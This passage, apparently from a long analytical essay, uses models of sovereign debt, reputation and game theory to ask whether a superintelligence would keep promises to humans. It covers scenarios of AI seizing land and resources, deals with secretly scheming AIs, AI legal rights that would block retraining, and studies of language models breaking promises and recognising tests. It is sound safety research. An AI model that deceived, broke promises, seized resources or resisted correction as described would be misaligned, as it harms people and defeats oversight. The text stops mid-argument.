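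The case against relying on human work is that it may become worth less than what people must consume to live. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* predicts that technological progress will eventually slow down, and that land and energy will then limit what an economy can produce, because investment cannot create more of them. Its author guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, but he concedes that the argument is not airtight.

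Suppose a woman's work is worth 20 a year to a superintelligence, and the land and energy that keep her alive would yield 50 a year if it used them for machines. Comparative advantage still determines which job she should do, but a superintelligence that controlled the land would be 30 a year better off without her. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people to horses, which we still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car. No economic law guarantees that there will be enough jobs for everyone, or that they will pay enough to live on.

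Each side could be right about its own part of the question. Comparative advantage shows that two parties gain more from trading than from leaving each other alone, but it assumes that each keeps its property if they don't trade. A superintelligence might also be able to take the property. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that an AI will trade with people who already have some way to protect themselves, but that the prospect of trade gives no extra security to people who don't. In its example, the AI could use a person's resources so much better that it would try to seize them even with a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of success.

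This makes comparative advantage a weak basis for trusting the bargain. Human work would give a superintelligence a reason to keep its promises only if something already stopped it from taking the land and energy that people need. For many people, the bargain is supposed to provide that protection.

### How large the promise is

Even if human work were worth very little to a superintelligence, it might be worth enough to make the superintelligence keep a small promise. If keeping a promise means giving up *R* once to preserve a benefit that lasts for ever, the benefit must be at least *R*(1 − δ)/δ a period, where δ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit of about 0.01 a period is enough to justify giving up 1. Both amounts would be trivial to a superintelligence with resources worth a million.

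Humans mostly want the superintelligence to keep giving something up, such as land that it leaves alone. If it gives up 1 unit of value in every period, it has to gain about 1.01 units in every period from keeping its word.

Being very rich would not give a superintelligence a reason to keep its promise. Keeping it would take only a small share of what the superintelligence owns, but its wealth does not appear in the inequality.

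Yudkowsky makes this point about sunlight in an essay quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the sun's output. He values this share at $77, on a scale where the sun's whole output is worth roughly $170 billion. He points out that comparative advantage doesn't show that Earth could use $77 of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could produce with it. If Earth could not, a superintelligence that let people keep their sunlight would give up $77 and get back less. The loss would be tiny, but on premise 4 the superintelligence would still have no reason to accept it.

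### Why a worker should care about a banker's loan

So far, the workers have refused to trust a government that cheats its bankers. They could instead keep working as long as they themselves are paid. With the same numbers and a constant workforce, the government would pay them, because keeping wages of *N* would lose it future gains worth 4.5*N*. But it would default on any loan from its bankers, so they would not lend. No one could do better by changing only their own behavior.

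Economists call such a stable pattern of behaviour an *equilibrium*. The version in which workers punish a default on the bankers is an equilibrium too. Once everyone has stopped trusting the government, it has no reputation to protect and would not pay a worker who went back, so each worker is right to refuse as long as the others do. The inequality shows that a spillover could make the government repay, but not that workers would react in the way this requires.

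Cole and Kehoe (1997) offer a reason in *Models of Sovereign Debt*. They suppose there is a small chance that the government is honest by nature and would suffer badly from breaking any contract. Otherwise it is "normal" and only weighs gains and losses. Only the government knows which type it is, and everybody knows when the relationship will end.

An honest government never breaks a contract, so if a government cheats its bankers, the workers learn that it is normal. They know that a normal government will not pay them in the final period, so they won't work then, and cooperation unravels backwards from there, as it did with the oil. A normal government that cheats anyone therefore loses everybody's trust.

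The chance that the government is honest can be surprisingly small. If *A* is 1.5 and *w* is 1, the government cannot promise a wage above 1.5, and workers want at least 1 on average, so they need to be at least two-thirds sure of getting paid. Only an honest government pays in the last period, so workers will work in that period only if the chance that it is honest is at least 2/3.

One period earlier, a normal government might pay to protect its reputation. Paying makes it look more honest, but since workers must already have expected payment with a probability of at least 2/3, it can multiply their estimate of the chance that the government is honest by at most 3/2. So with two periods left, workers need a starting estimate of only 4/9. With three periods left, they need only 8/27, which is two-thirds of 4/9.

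By the same reasoning, a 1% chance that the government is honest is enough for people to start work when 12 periods are left, and a one-in-a-million chance is enough when 35 are left. With more time than that, a normal government is certain to pay its workers. Bankers need a few more periods, because defaulting on the loan is more tempting. If *N* is 1 and the chance of honesty is 1%, the government will repay the 1.11 as long as about 16 periods remain. As the relationship gets longer, the repayment that the workforce can support approaches 3.5*N*, the same figure as in the version that never ends.

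Cole and Kehoe do not think this honest kind of government has to exist. Bankers and workers need only a slight doubt about why the government behaves well, and the normal government can exploit that doubt. This makes the spillover a reasonable conclusion for workers, rather than one convention among many.

But bankers' doubt about whether a government is honest is not enough to revive lending. If the loan is the government's only relationship, bankers lend very little at first and more as they become convinced of its honesty, so that it can't become self-sufficient too early. When it is unlikely to be honest, such a government does hardly better than one without credit. People who gave a young AI its freedom in small steps would meet the same difficulty, because its good behaviour at each step might only mean that it still wanted the next one.

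The length of the relationship matters too. If a superintelligence needed human labour for only ten more periods, people would do any work on trust only if they thought there was at least about a 1.7% chance that it was honest. They would need to be more confident than that to make it a loan.

### Who would notice a promise broken to humans

The honest-government model assumes that honesty is all or nothing. Cole and Kehoe's earlier paper considers what happens if a government might be honest with workers only. Workers who see it cheat the bankers then learn that it is not honest with everyone, but it may still be honest with them. If they think this likely enough, they keep working and the spillover disappears. *Models of Sovereign Debt* nevertheless claims that reputation will support lending whatever other kinds of government are possible, provided that one kind hates breaking both sorts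 of contract. The earlier example gives a good reason to doubt this.

Events in Peru show how people may draw broader conclusions from a broken promise. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10% of exports. He also revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies and eventually nationalized one of them. More investors then moved their money abroad, and in 1987 he announced a plan to nationalize banks and insurance companies. Cole and Kehoe interpret his treatment of foreign creditors and oil companies as a warning to other investors about their own property. Because he broke both kinds of agreement at once, it is hard to tell how much of the alarm came from the debt. Investors could also move their money out of his reach, whereas people might have nowhere to put theirs that a superintelligence couldn't reach.

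In Peru, bystanders could draw a conclusion, but if a superintelligence broke a promise to all of humanity, no human would be a bystander. People would certainly learn not to trust it, but it would lose only whatever their work was still worth to it. If it broke a promise to one country and kept its promises to the rest, people elsewhere might worry that they would be next, or they might decide that it was honest with them.

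Broken treaties are a discouraging precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that Europeans broke agreements with Native Americans despite any harm they expected to their reputations. They add that the European powers' diplomatic reputations were already blemished. Another European government could also take a broken treaty as a sign of how its rival treated Native nations, without expecting the same treatment itself.

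They also expect an AI's honesty to be selective. It might keep its agreements only with those who can tell in advance whether it will, just as a used-car dealer might be honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter page on the same website, argues that humans cannot tell in advance which AIs will keep a deal, so they treat trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs alike, and an AI gains nothing by being trustworthy. The workers in Cole and Kehoe's model cannot tell in advance whether the government is trustworthy either, but it still behaves well because they can watch what it does and stop working. The objection is therefore strongest when humans hand over everything at once, because anything they learn afterwards comes too late to use.

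Other powerful AIs, or observers unknown to us, might also see how a superintelligence treated humans, and it could want lasting relationships with them. Cole and Kehoe show, for instance, that their reasoning extends to a mutual defence pact, in which each side helps the other because it may need help later. But these observers would have to learn about the broken promise and take it as evidence of how the superintelligence would treat them. If they could examine its reasoning directly, as Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences could do with each other, they would have less need to judge it by its treatment of humans. Even a small chance of losing a valuable partner could matter. If breaking a promise carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a relationship worth 10,000, it would be worth giving up as much as 10 to keep the promise. This could protect a promise to humans that required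 a small sacrifice, but not one that required giving up 50.

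## Sanctions, pledged assets and payment in advance

Premise 1 is that humans could not punish a superintelligence for breaking its promise, or hold anything it would lose by doing so. Most lenders to states have had at least a little of this power, and Bulow and Rogoff believe it is the main reason states repay. If humans could keep some of it, the bargain would not have to depend on reputation.

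### What a creditor's threat is worth

Under Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem, a debt cannot exceed the damage that creditors could do to the debtor. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, they calculate how much creditors can collect from a debtor that can ask for new terms at any time.

Suppose a country produces goods every year that would sell for 100 abroad but are worth only 20 at home. If it defaults, its creditors cannot touch goods that stay at home, but they can seize shipments and block the short-term credit that exporters rely on. Suppose this would cost the country 15% of its export revenue. It could still export and keep 85, so it will not pay its creditors more than 15 a year to leave its trade alone. At an interest rate of 5%, a payment of 15 every year is worth 300 today, so lenders will not lend more than that.

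A stronger threat brings in more money, but only up to a point. If creditors could destroy 90% of the revenue, the country would rather use its goods at home than export them without consent. The most it could lose is therefore the 80 that it gains from trade. It can usually settle for less than that, because it can reject the creditors' demand, leave the goods in port and make a counter-offer. Delay hurts both sides. The goods spoil, the country wants its money soon, and the banks could be earning interest elsewhere. Bulow and Rogoff show that the creditors' share of the revenue then comes to

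(*g* + *i*)/(2*g* + *i* + *r*),

where *g* is the rate at which the goods spoil, *i* is the country's rate of impatience and *r* is the interest rate. With *g* and *i* at 10% and *r* at 5%, the creditors get 57 a year, although they could destroy 90. If the country were more patient, with *i* at 6%, they would get 52.

So the country pays whichever is smallest: the damage creditors could do, its gain from trade, or the share bargaining gives them. Nobody imposes sanctions in this model, because both sides do better by agreeing at once.

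Real threats are often modest. Bulow and Rogoff report that Peruvian officials estimated the cost of getting round trade sanctions at 10% to 15% of the value of the country's trade. Modest threats can still work. In 1965 Kennecott Copper sold Chile 51% of its operations there. After Chile nationalized them, Kennecott used legal pressure to win compensation that exceeded the operations' book value before the sale.

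The amount written in the contract matters much less than what creditors can make a country pay. Once the debt exceeds that, they lose almost nothing by forgiving a tenth of it and gain almost nothing if it grows. Similarly, a superintelligence might promise humans half of everything it produced. If their obstruction could reduce its output by only 1%, it would renegotiate and give them no more than 1%.

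### A lender whose power is fading

The simplest version of the model assumes that creditors can do the same damage every year, but humans could do less each year to a system that was becoming independent of them. Suppose that by closing chip plants they could do it 30 units of damage this year, 20 next year, 10 the year after and none from then on. The system would pay at most those amounts to avoid the damage, and at 5% interest the payments would be worth at most 58 today. If humans could do 30 units of damage every year forever, the payments could be worth up to 630.

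Humans would also be in a hurry, like creditors who have to settle quickly because they are losing leverage over a debtor. A debtor whose position improves every month can keep haggling. Patience made a borrower's reputation more valuable, but here it helps the borrower drive a harder bargain.

Humans might do better to ask for the whole 58 at once. Bulow and Rogoff rule out large payments in advance because their debtor is less patient than its banks, so paying early would be too expensive for it. A superintelligence might be more patient than humans, and both sides could then gain if it paid early. But it would need to trust humans not to take the money and close the plants anyway. Bulow and Rogoff's banks can give that assurance by signing a contract that their own courts will enforce.

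### Punishing, leaving and paying tax

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a revision of his 2025 paper, Thompson (2026) considers a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants something they own, which in his example is zinc. He starts with humans who can punish it and then takes away their advantages one at a time.

At first, humans can respond to a theft by taking the zinc back and cutting the system's electricity or computing power. They will do this only if they would lose less by punishing the theft than by putting up with it. If they would lose 10 from the theft and 4 from the punishment, the threat is credible and the system buys its zinc, but if they would lose 15 from the punishment, the system steals it.

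A severe sanction could therefore give humans little protection. If hospitals ran on the superintelligence, switching it off might do far more harm than losing whatever it had withheld. The superintelligence could also break a large promise in many steps, each too small to be worth punishing. Sanctions also hurt bystanders. Bulow and Rogoff point out that a debtor's trading partners suffer when creditors obstruct its exports, so the debtor and its banks can sometimes get those countries' taxpayers to contribute to a settlement. Similarly, people who relied on a superintelligence's medicines might press their governments to accept its terms.

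Next, Thompson supposes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. If it takes everything, some people will move to a rival that takes less. It can instead *skim*, which means taking little enough that they stay. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later period after people have left, and *T* what it gets in every period by skimming. With a discount factor of δ, skimming is worth *T*/(1 − δ) and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). It skims if

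δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is the extra amount it gets today by taking everything. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, it skims as long as δ is at least 0.67. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and taking everything is worth only 190.

People don't have to believe anything the superintelligence says, because they can see how much it takes and leave if it takes too much. But they need somewhere better to go and a way to get there. A superintelligence that could take all their property might also be able to close its borders, or agree with its rivals to turn migrants away.

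Thompson then considers a single superintelligence that rules everyone and that humans can neither punish nor leave. He applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a stake in what his subjects produce. If the superintelligence takes everything, people have little reason to keep producing, so it will get less later. The condition is the same as before, except that *T* is now a tax and *s* is what it can take from people who have mostly stopped working. With the same numbers, δ must again be at least 0.67 for it to tax people rather than take everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

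Taxation would be a poor substitute for what humans hoped to get from the bargain. In Thompson's model, they receive nothing in return for the tax, which leaves them just enough to make it worthwhile to keep producing. He accepts that the superintelligence might enslave people, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education to the extent that these made them more productive. This would not protect people who could not work.

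He also suggests that the superintelligence might limit its own power, perhaps by fixing its tax rates in advance, so that people would invest more. People would have to trust it, because it could raise the tax after they had invested. It would need a way to bind itself, which is what the bargain lacks.

### Whether it would want what humans make

Taxation beats plunder only if the superintelligence is worse off once people stop producing. But it could put its own machines on the land people had used, and whatever those machines produced would count towards *s*. The table shows how patient the superintelligence has to be as *s* rises, with *S* fixed at 100 and *T* at 40.

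| What it gets each period after plunder (*s*) | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None |

Even the most patient superintelligence takes everything once its machines can produce as much as it would collect in tax. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave, and that it is impatient. The table shows that impatience is not required if the superintelligence can replace humans.

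He defends his assumption with comparative advantage, which gives a superintelligence a reason to trade with people but not to leave them the land and energy they use. He also argues that a self-sufficient superintelligence, which uses nothing humans make, would have little reason to steal from them. In his view it might still do them great harm, for example through pollution, but they might be able to pay it to stop. But a system that can make everything it needs may still want more land to make it on. Humans would also have to find a payment that it wanted and could not take.

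### When the superintelligence pays first

In Thompson's bleakest case, a superintelligence gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many others are competing for the same zinc. It gains nothing by leaving them enough to keep producing, so it takes any surplus it finds. People therefore produce only what they need to live.

But it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. It can take the little that people have, ignore them and use its time elsewhere, or pay them now to mine zinc for it later. Let *E* be what it gains from the trade, *I* what it gains by ignoring them, and β its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. It pays in advance if

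β ≥ *I*/*E*.

If *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, it pays as long as β is at least 0.6.

This is a cash-in-advance contract like the ones Bulow and Rogoff's country buys after defaulting. The superintelligence pays first because nobody would expect it to pay afterwards. Humans are now the debtor, and they deliver the zinc because otherwise the superintelligence would take what they have. It can give them credit because it is strong enough to collect.

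None of Thompson's cases requires humans to trust a superintelligence's promise. Humans either punish it, watch what it takes, pay its taxes or wait until it has paid. His argument may give some reason to hope that people would survive, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would repay a loan.

Payment in advance also has weaknesses. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's study of bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Like those bandits, a superintelligence could use threats. It could order people to mine zinc and hurt them if they refused, an option that the model leaves out. It might also take back payments such as machines, though not food that people had already eaten.

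### Repayment in instalments

Humans could try to collect payment in stages, while the system still depends on them. Suppose they plan to hand over control in ten steps. The system values each step at 10, and it promises to give humans something it values at 6 after each one.

After the tenth step the system has nothing more to wait for, so it keeps the last 6. Humans who expect this won't take the tenth step, which leaves the system no reason to pay for the ninth, and so on back to the first. Cooperation over the shared oil failed in the same way. If the system has to pay before each step, the same problem arises with the humans, who could take its last payment and keep control.

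Transferring control in a hundred steps instead of ten would limit how much either side could lose from one broken promise. But control may not divide evenly. If the system is strong enough after the sixth step to seize the rest, the exchange effectively ends there, and humans would have received only five payments, or six if the system paid before each step.

Humans would also need to ask for things that the system could not take back later. A cure for a disease would suit them better than land or money, because people who had recovered would stay recovered. The protection humans want most is from the superintelligence itself, and it can't deliver that in advance unless it gives up the ability to harm them.

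### Pledges and irrevocable steps

States may face a similar difficulty. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who aren't convinced might attack before the United States gains a decisive advantage. Like the superintelligence, the United States would have to make a believable promise before it became too strong for others to hold it to account.

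A country developing AI could make a large sacrifice now to show good faith, but this would prove very little. Suppose that being left alone to develop AI is worth 50 to a country that means to keep its word and 200 to one that plans to conquer its rivals. Both would give up 40 to calm the rivals' fears, and only the would-be conqueror would give up 100. The sacrifice also wouldn't make a later attack less attractive, even if the country repeated it every year, so long as it was the same however the country used its power. Humans should therefore value what a young AI gives them for its direct benefits, not as evidence that the AI will keep giving.

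A pledge can do more, because the borrower loses it only by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. Sovereign borrowers usually have little to pledge, since their most valuable property is at home, but an owner can use computers from a distance. Humans could in principle host a superintelligence's computers on the same terms.

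Patell and Guest see three difficulties with such a pledge:

- **When to return it.** If the owner gets the assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day. Chips avoid this problem because the owner can use them for as long as the host keeps them.
- **How large it should be.** Chips worth 100 will deter an attack that would gain their owner 60. They will not deter it once the gain has grown to 600, so the pledge has to grow with the owner's power.
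- **How to keep it safe.** The owner might seize the chips by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the owner would have to strike both the rival and the host at once.

A superintelligence would have another way out. It could build computers elsewhere until it no longer needed the ones that humans held.

The most ambitious approach is to make betrayal impossible instead of only discouraging it, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might build only AI systems that lacked the most dangerous abilities or that refused to use them against other countries. It might also build weapons that could fire only in response to an attack.

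Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Rivals would have to inspect the systems they knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. Ordinary research could still lead to new weapons. AI systems also help build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next. If a superintelligence were designing its own successors, humans would need to understand them well enough to tell whether the restriction had survived.

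Patell and Guest think restraint is hardest to make credible when everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, though several measures together might be enough even then. Their proposals work better if rivals doubt that such power is possible or expect it to be temporary, because the United States then only has to make attacking it look riskier than holding back. The bargain with a superintelligence is closer to the first case, since humans would be giving up their power deliberately and probably for good.

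### When humans are the debtor

Some proposals avoid the need to trust a superintelligence by having humans make a deal with a much weaker AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. A company would offer such an AI money to spend on its own goals. In return, the AI would reveal that its goals conflict with the company's, stop sabotaging safety research and point out security holes.

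In this deal, the AI delivers first and humans pay later. Most of the money would stay invested until society was stable and people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side. The AI is not a legal person, so it cannot sue if humans don't pay.

The lender's position weakens with time in this deal too. By the time payment is due, humans will probably have replaced the AI with better systems and no longer need it. They may still want a good reputation with newer AIs, which could learn from their training data how people treated earlier ones. Redwood Research recommends paying immediately whenever humans can check the results immediately, partly to build that reputation. But humans have the least reason to protect it after the danger has passed, when most of the money is due.

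Humans can make up for some of the AI's doubt by offering more. If the AI would accept a guaranteed payment of 10 but thinks it has a 25% chance of getting paid, an offer of 40 might be enough. Redwood Research warns that an offer may look less credible if it is too generous.

**Contract rights.** The most direct remedy is to let AIs sue. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, proposes giving them the right to make contracts, own property and claim damages, as companies can. In its model, humans and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

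A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead want the law to support many small trades, such as exchanging computing power for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are together worth more than a successful attack.

That total leaves out discounting. More trades can make up for discounting only if the traders are very patient, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed. With a discount factor of 0.99 from one trade to the next, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300. The factor has to be above 0.9994, which is reasonable if the two sides trade every hour but much less so if they trade once a year. Even with a factor that high, each side should attack if it expects the other to.

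Salib and Goldstein also accept that their proposal would stop protecting humans if human labour lost all its value to AIs. They think this is avoidable, and that people could remain useful long after AIs had overtaken them. A commenter on Nardo's (2025) LessWrong post *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* objects that if an AI had the right to own itself, developers could no longer retrain it without its consent, which would make it harder to correct or control.

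Redwood Research's own proposal does not require new rights. The AI company would donate the money to a foundation whose trustees would have a duty to represent the AI's interests without breaking the law or endangering humanity. The AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company. But the law was not written for such an arrangement, and the trustees' duty might be hard to enforce, so Redwood Research wants to choose trustees who care about the mission.

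Nardo's scheme, which came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, uses ordinary contracts between humans. The AI names several people it trusts. Each agrees to recommend publicly that the AI work for the company, and the company agrees to pay them if the AI behaves well and would spend the money acceptably. If the company doesn't pay, they can sue. They also promise the AI to spend the money as it asks, but no court would enforce that promise.

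| Scheme | Who can sue the company | Whom the AI has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Contract rights | The AI | Courts, to rule against humans in its favour |
| Foundation | The foundation, if the company withholds the donation | The trustees |
| Contracts with trusted people | The people it has named | Those people, to pass the money on |

Nardo doubts that AIs will get legal rights, and that courts will have tested those rights, soon enough for these deals. His scheme relies on courts only for what they already do, but it gives the named people a chance to keep the money. One reader suggests that an escrow agent could hold the money while the named people decide only whether the AI has earned it. Another asks what would stop the company from quietly settling with those people.

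A harder problem for all three schemes is that the company controls much of what the AI sees, so it could show the AI a fake contract. Nardo admits to having no clever solution. An AI that could explore the internet freely would be harder to fool, but another commenter replies that it would also be harder to monitor. Courts may also be too slow, since a more powerful AI could take over before a judge heard the case.

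One reader opposes the whole approach, fearing it would make blackmail by AIs more credible and put researchers in debt to systems that are very good at manipulating people. Another finds the scheme promising but would pay nothing until the danger from AI was over, which protects humans but makes the AI wait a long time.

Nardo now thinks that an AI's confidence in such a deal would come mostly from knowing that particular people tend to keep their promises, and much less from the legal arrangements.

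## Reasons to keep a promise that do not depend on future credit

Premise 4 is that the superintelligence keeps a promise only if doing so serves its other aims. Economists usually assume the same about states. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff list the reasons a country might repay "aside from a sense of moral obligation", and leave moral obligation out of their model.

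A bank can safely assume that a borrower has no conscience, because at worst it will lend too little. But the assumption describes people badly. In a one-shot trust game, one player can send money to another, who may return some of it or keep it all. If receivers cared only about money, they would return nothing, so nobody would send any. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) points out that real people typically don't behave this way.

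Leaving conscience out is also the cautious choice for humans deciding whether to free an AI, because they could lose everything if they trust it wrongly. But refusing to free it is also risky, especially if a reckless rival is about to build something worse. If people could build a system that would keep its word, premise 4 might lead them to turn down a deal that would have saved them.

### Three motives for paying

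A superintelligence might keep a promise because it valued promise-keeping in itself, or because it cared about the people it had promised. Suppose it has promised a village that it will leave a forest standing, and the trees then catch a disease that makes the villagers ill. A system that valued promise-keeping would leave the forest alone unless the villagers released it from its promise, whereas one that cared about the villagers would want to cut the trees down. The second system would have protected the villagers even if it had never promised them anything.

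A superintelligence might also keep its promise because it is the kind of agent that others could rightly predict would do so. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man whose car breaks down in the desert. The only other driver nearby would take him home for a large reward, which he can pay only once he gets there. The man cares only about himself and cannot hide his intentions. They both know he would have no reason to pay once he was home, so the driver leaves him behind. He would have been better off as someone who keeps such promises, even though he would have gained nothing from the payment itself.

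| Motive | Would it help the same people without a promise? | Would it keep a promise that no longer benefited them? | Would it pay if nobody could have foreseen its choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing promises | No | Yes | Yes |
| Caring about the people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Being predictable | No | Yes, if others had foreseen that | No |

If a superintelligence cared enough about people, the bargain would be almost unnecessary. If it valued only promises, the outcome for people would depend heavily on how they had worded the agreement. If it kept the bargain only because others could predict that it would, the bargain would depend on how well humans could predict its behavior.

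### Why an AI might lack honour

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that a superintelligence probably won't value promises for their own sake. They first explain why people do. Keeping promises helps someone who deals with the same partners repeatedly, but the benefit of a good reputation comes much later. A general distaste for lying and cheating evolved more easily than a tendency to be honest only when reputation was at stake, so people sometimes keep their word even when it no longer benefits them.

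On this account, honour is a shortcut that happened to suit our ancestors. An AI's aims come from a different process, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its answers. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would produce the same shortcut. A capable AI would still keep its word when that was useful, but it could judge the usefulness case by case.

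Next they consider an AI whose developers train it to keep deals. People's taste for sugar and fat once led them to nourishing food but now leads them to ice cream. Training might likewise produce a preference that matches promise-keeping in the training examples but leads to strange behavior in other situations. A superintelligence with a taste for kept promises might, for example, make billions of trivial promises to copies of itself and keep every one. Keeping people happy and free is unlikely to be the best way to satisfy such a taste.

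Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they think this behaviour is a mask that will stop controlling the system as it becomes more intelligent. They treat the later system as a different person, so the earlier one may be unable to bind it to a deal, even if it sincerely wants to.

### How far the argument goes

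The evolutionary account explains why people are honest, but it doesn't show that honesty is hard to produce in other ways. Evolution could favour only honesty that helped people have descendants, whereas developers can choose to reward honesty that brings the AI no benefit. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), for instance, uses fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to shape how models behave in games of trust and bargaining.

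Models from different developers behave very differently. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 490 scenarios in which each side does better by acting selfishly, but both lose if both do so. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the option best for both sides together 98% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The scenarios test cooperation rather than promise-keeping, but the results suggest that selfish behaviour is not inevitable in an AI.

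Training an AI to keep the bargain is harder, because developers cannot safely give it real power over humanity and reward it for keeping its word. They can only invent such situations. An AI that recognized that a situation was invented might behave well because it expected a reward, and developers would see the same behaviour as from an honest one. Cobben and colleagues found signs that a model had recognized a test and changed its behaviour in only 0.34% of cases on average, but a far more capable system might recognize tests more often and reveal this less in what it writes.

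Another reply is that keeping the promise would take few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans asking for a significant fraction of the universe, but people could ask for much less. If a superintelligence owned a million units of resources and keeping its promise took 100, it would only have to value its word at one ten-thousandth of what it owned. Asking for so little doesn't help if premise 4 is true, as with Earth's share of sunlight, but it matters a great deal if premise 4 is even slightly false.

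How much the loss matters depends on the system's other aims. A system that wanted to build as many machines as possible would value every unit equally, however many it had, while one that gained less and less from each extra unit would care little about losing 100. The objection about ice cream still applies, since a weak preference for something that only resembles promise-keeping might not protect people, however little the system had to give up to do so.

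Humans sometimes honour promises to the powerless, as the United States does with its yearly payment to the Six Nations. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention rulers who rewarded their foreign supporters generously. Such cases show that power doesn't always destroy honour in beings who already have it. The disagreement is mainly about whether training can give an AI something similar, and whether it would last.

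### Whether current models keep their word

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the promises of nine language models in six simple games. In one game, every player has five tokens and can put some into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. With three players, each token in the pool returns only half a token to its giver, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

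The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without hurting the group, it did so 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. In their written reasoning, most of the models usually showed little sign of recognizing that they were breaking a promise.

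The researchers assigned these models their promises and told each model that its goal was to maximize its payout. A person who hears that the aim of a card game is to win money will probably bluff, but her bluffing is little evidence of whether she repays her friends.

In a second experiment, members of the same team let models make their own promises (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Lie*). They put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude never broke its promises in a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, but broke them 61.9% of the time in a game where somebody had to volunteer to give up some reward. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games.

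Some broken promises hurt no one. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 and Llama each broke more than 96% of their promises when they played with copies of themselves. The GPT-5.2 players promised to order cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. The Llama players promised to order expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and they earned an average of 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 players.

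Some models became more honest with experience. Claude broke every promise in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. It may have learned that lying backfires when the other players remember, which would give it a reason to keep promises only while the game continued. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they soon announced their orders truthfully but kept ordering expensive meals at each other's expense.

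Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for AI systems in ordinary use. The results are even weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because no model in these games had the power to take everything and each was instructed to do well for itself. Even a perfect record would not show that a system would keep its promises once it was strong, since a dishonest system might also behave well until then.

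### Programs that can read each other

Humans would not have to rely on an AI's record if they could inspect how it makes decisions. Game theorists have studied this possibility with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each choose to stay silent or inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Informing saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so two selfish prisoners who will never meet again both inform.

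Now suppose that two computer programs play the game and each can read the other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would both stay silent, and neither side could gain by using a different program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that even an irrelevant comment in one program's code would make the other betray it.

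Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but they do cooperate:

1. Suppose that there is a proof that both programs will cooperate. Each program would find it, and so each would cooperate.
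2. This reasoning is itself a proof that *if* their cooperation has a proof, they will cooperate.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, covers statements of this kind. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement.
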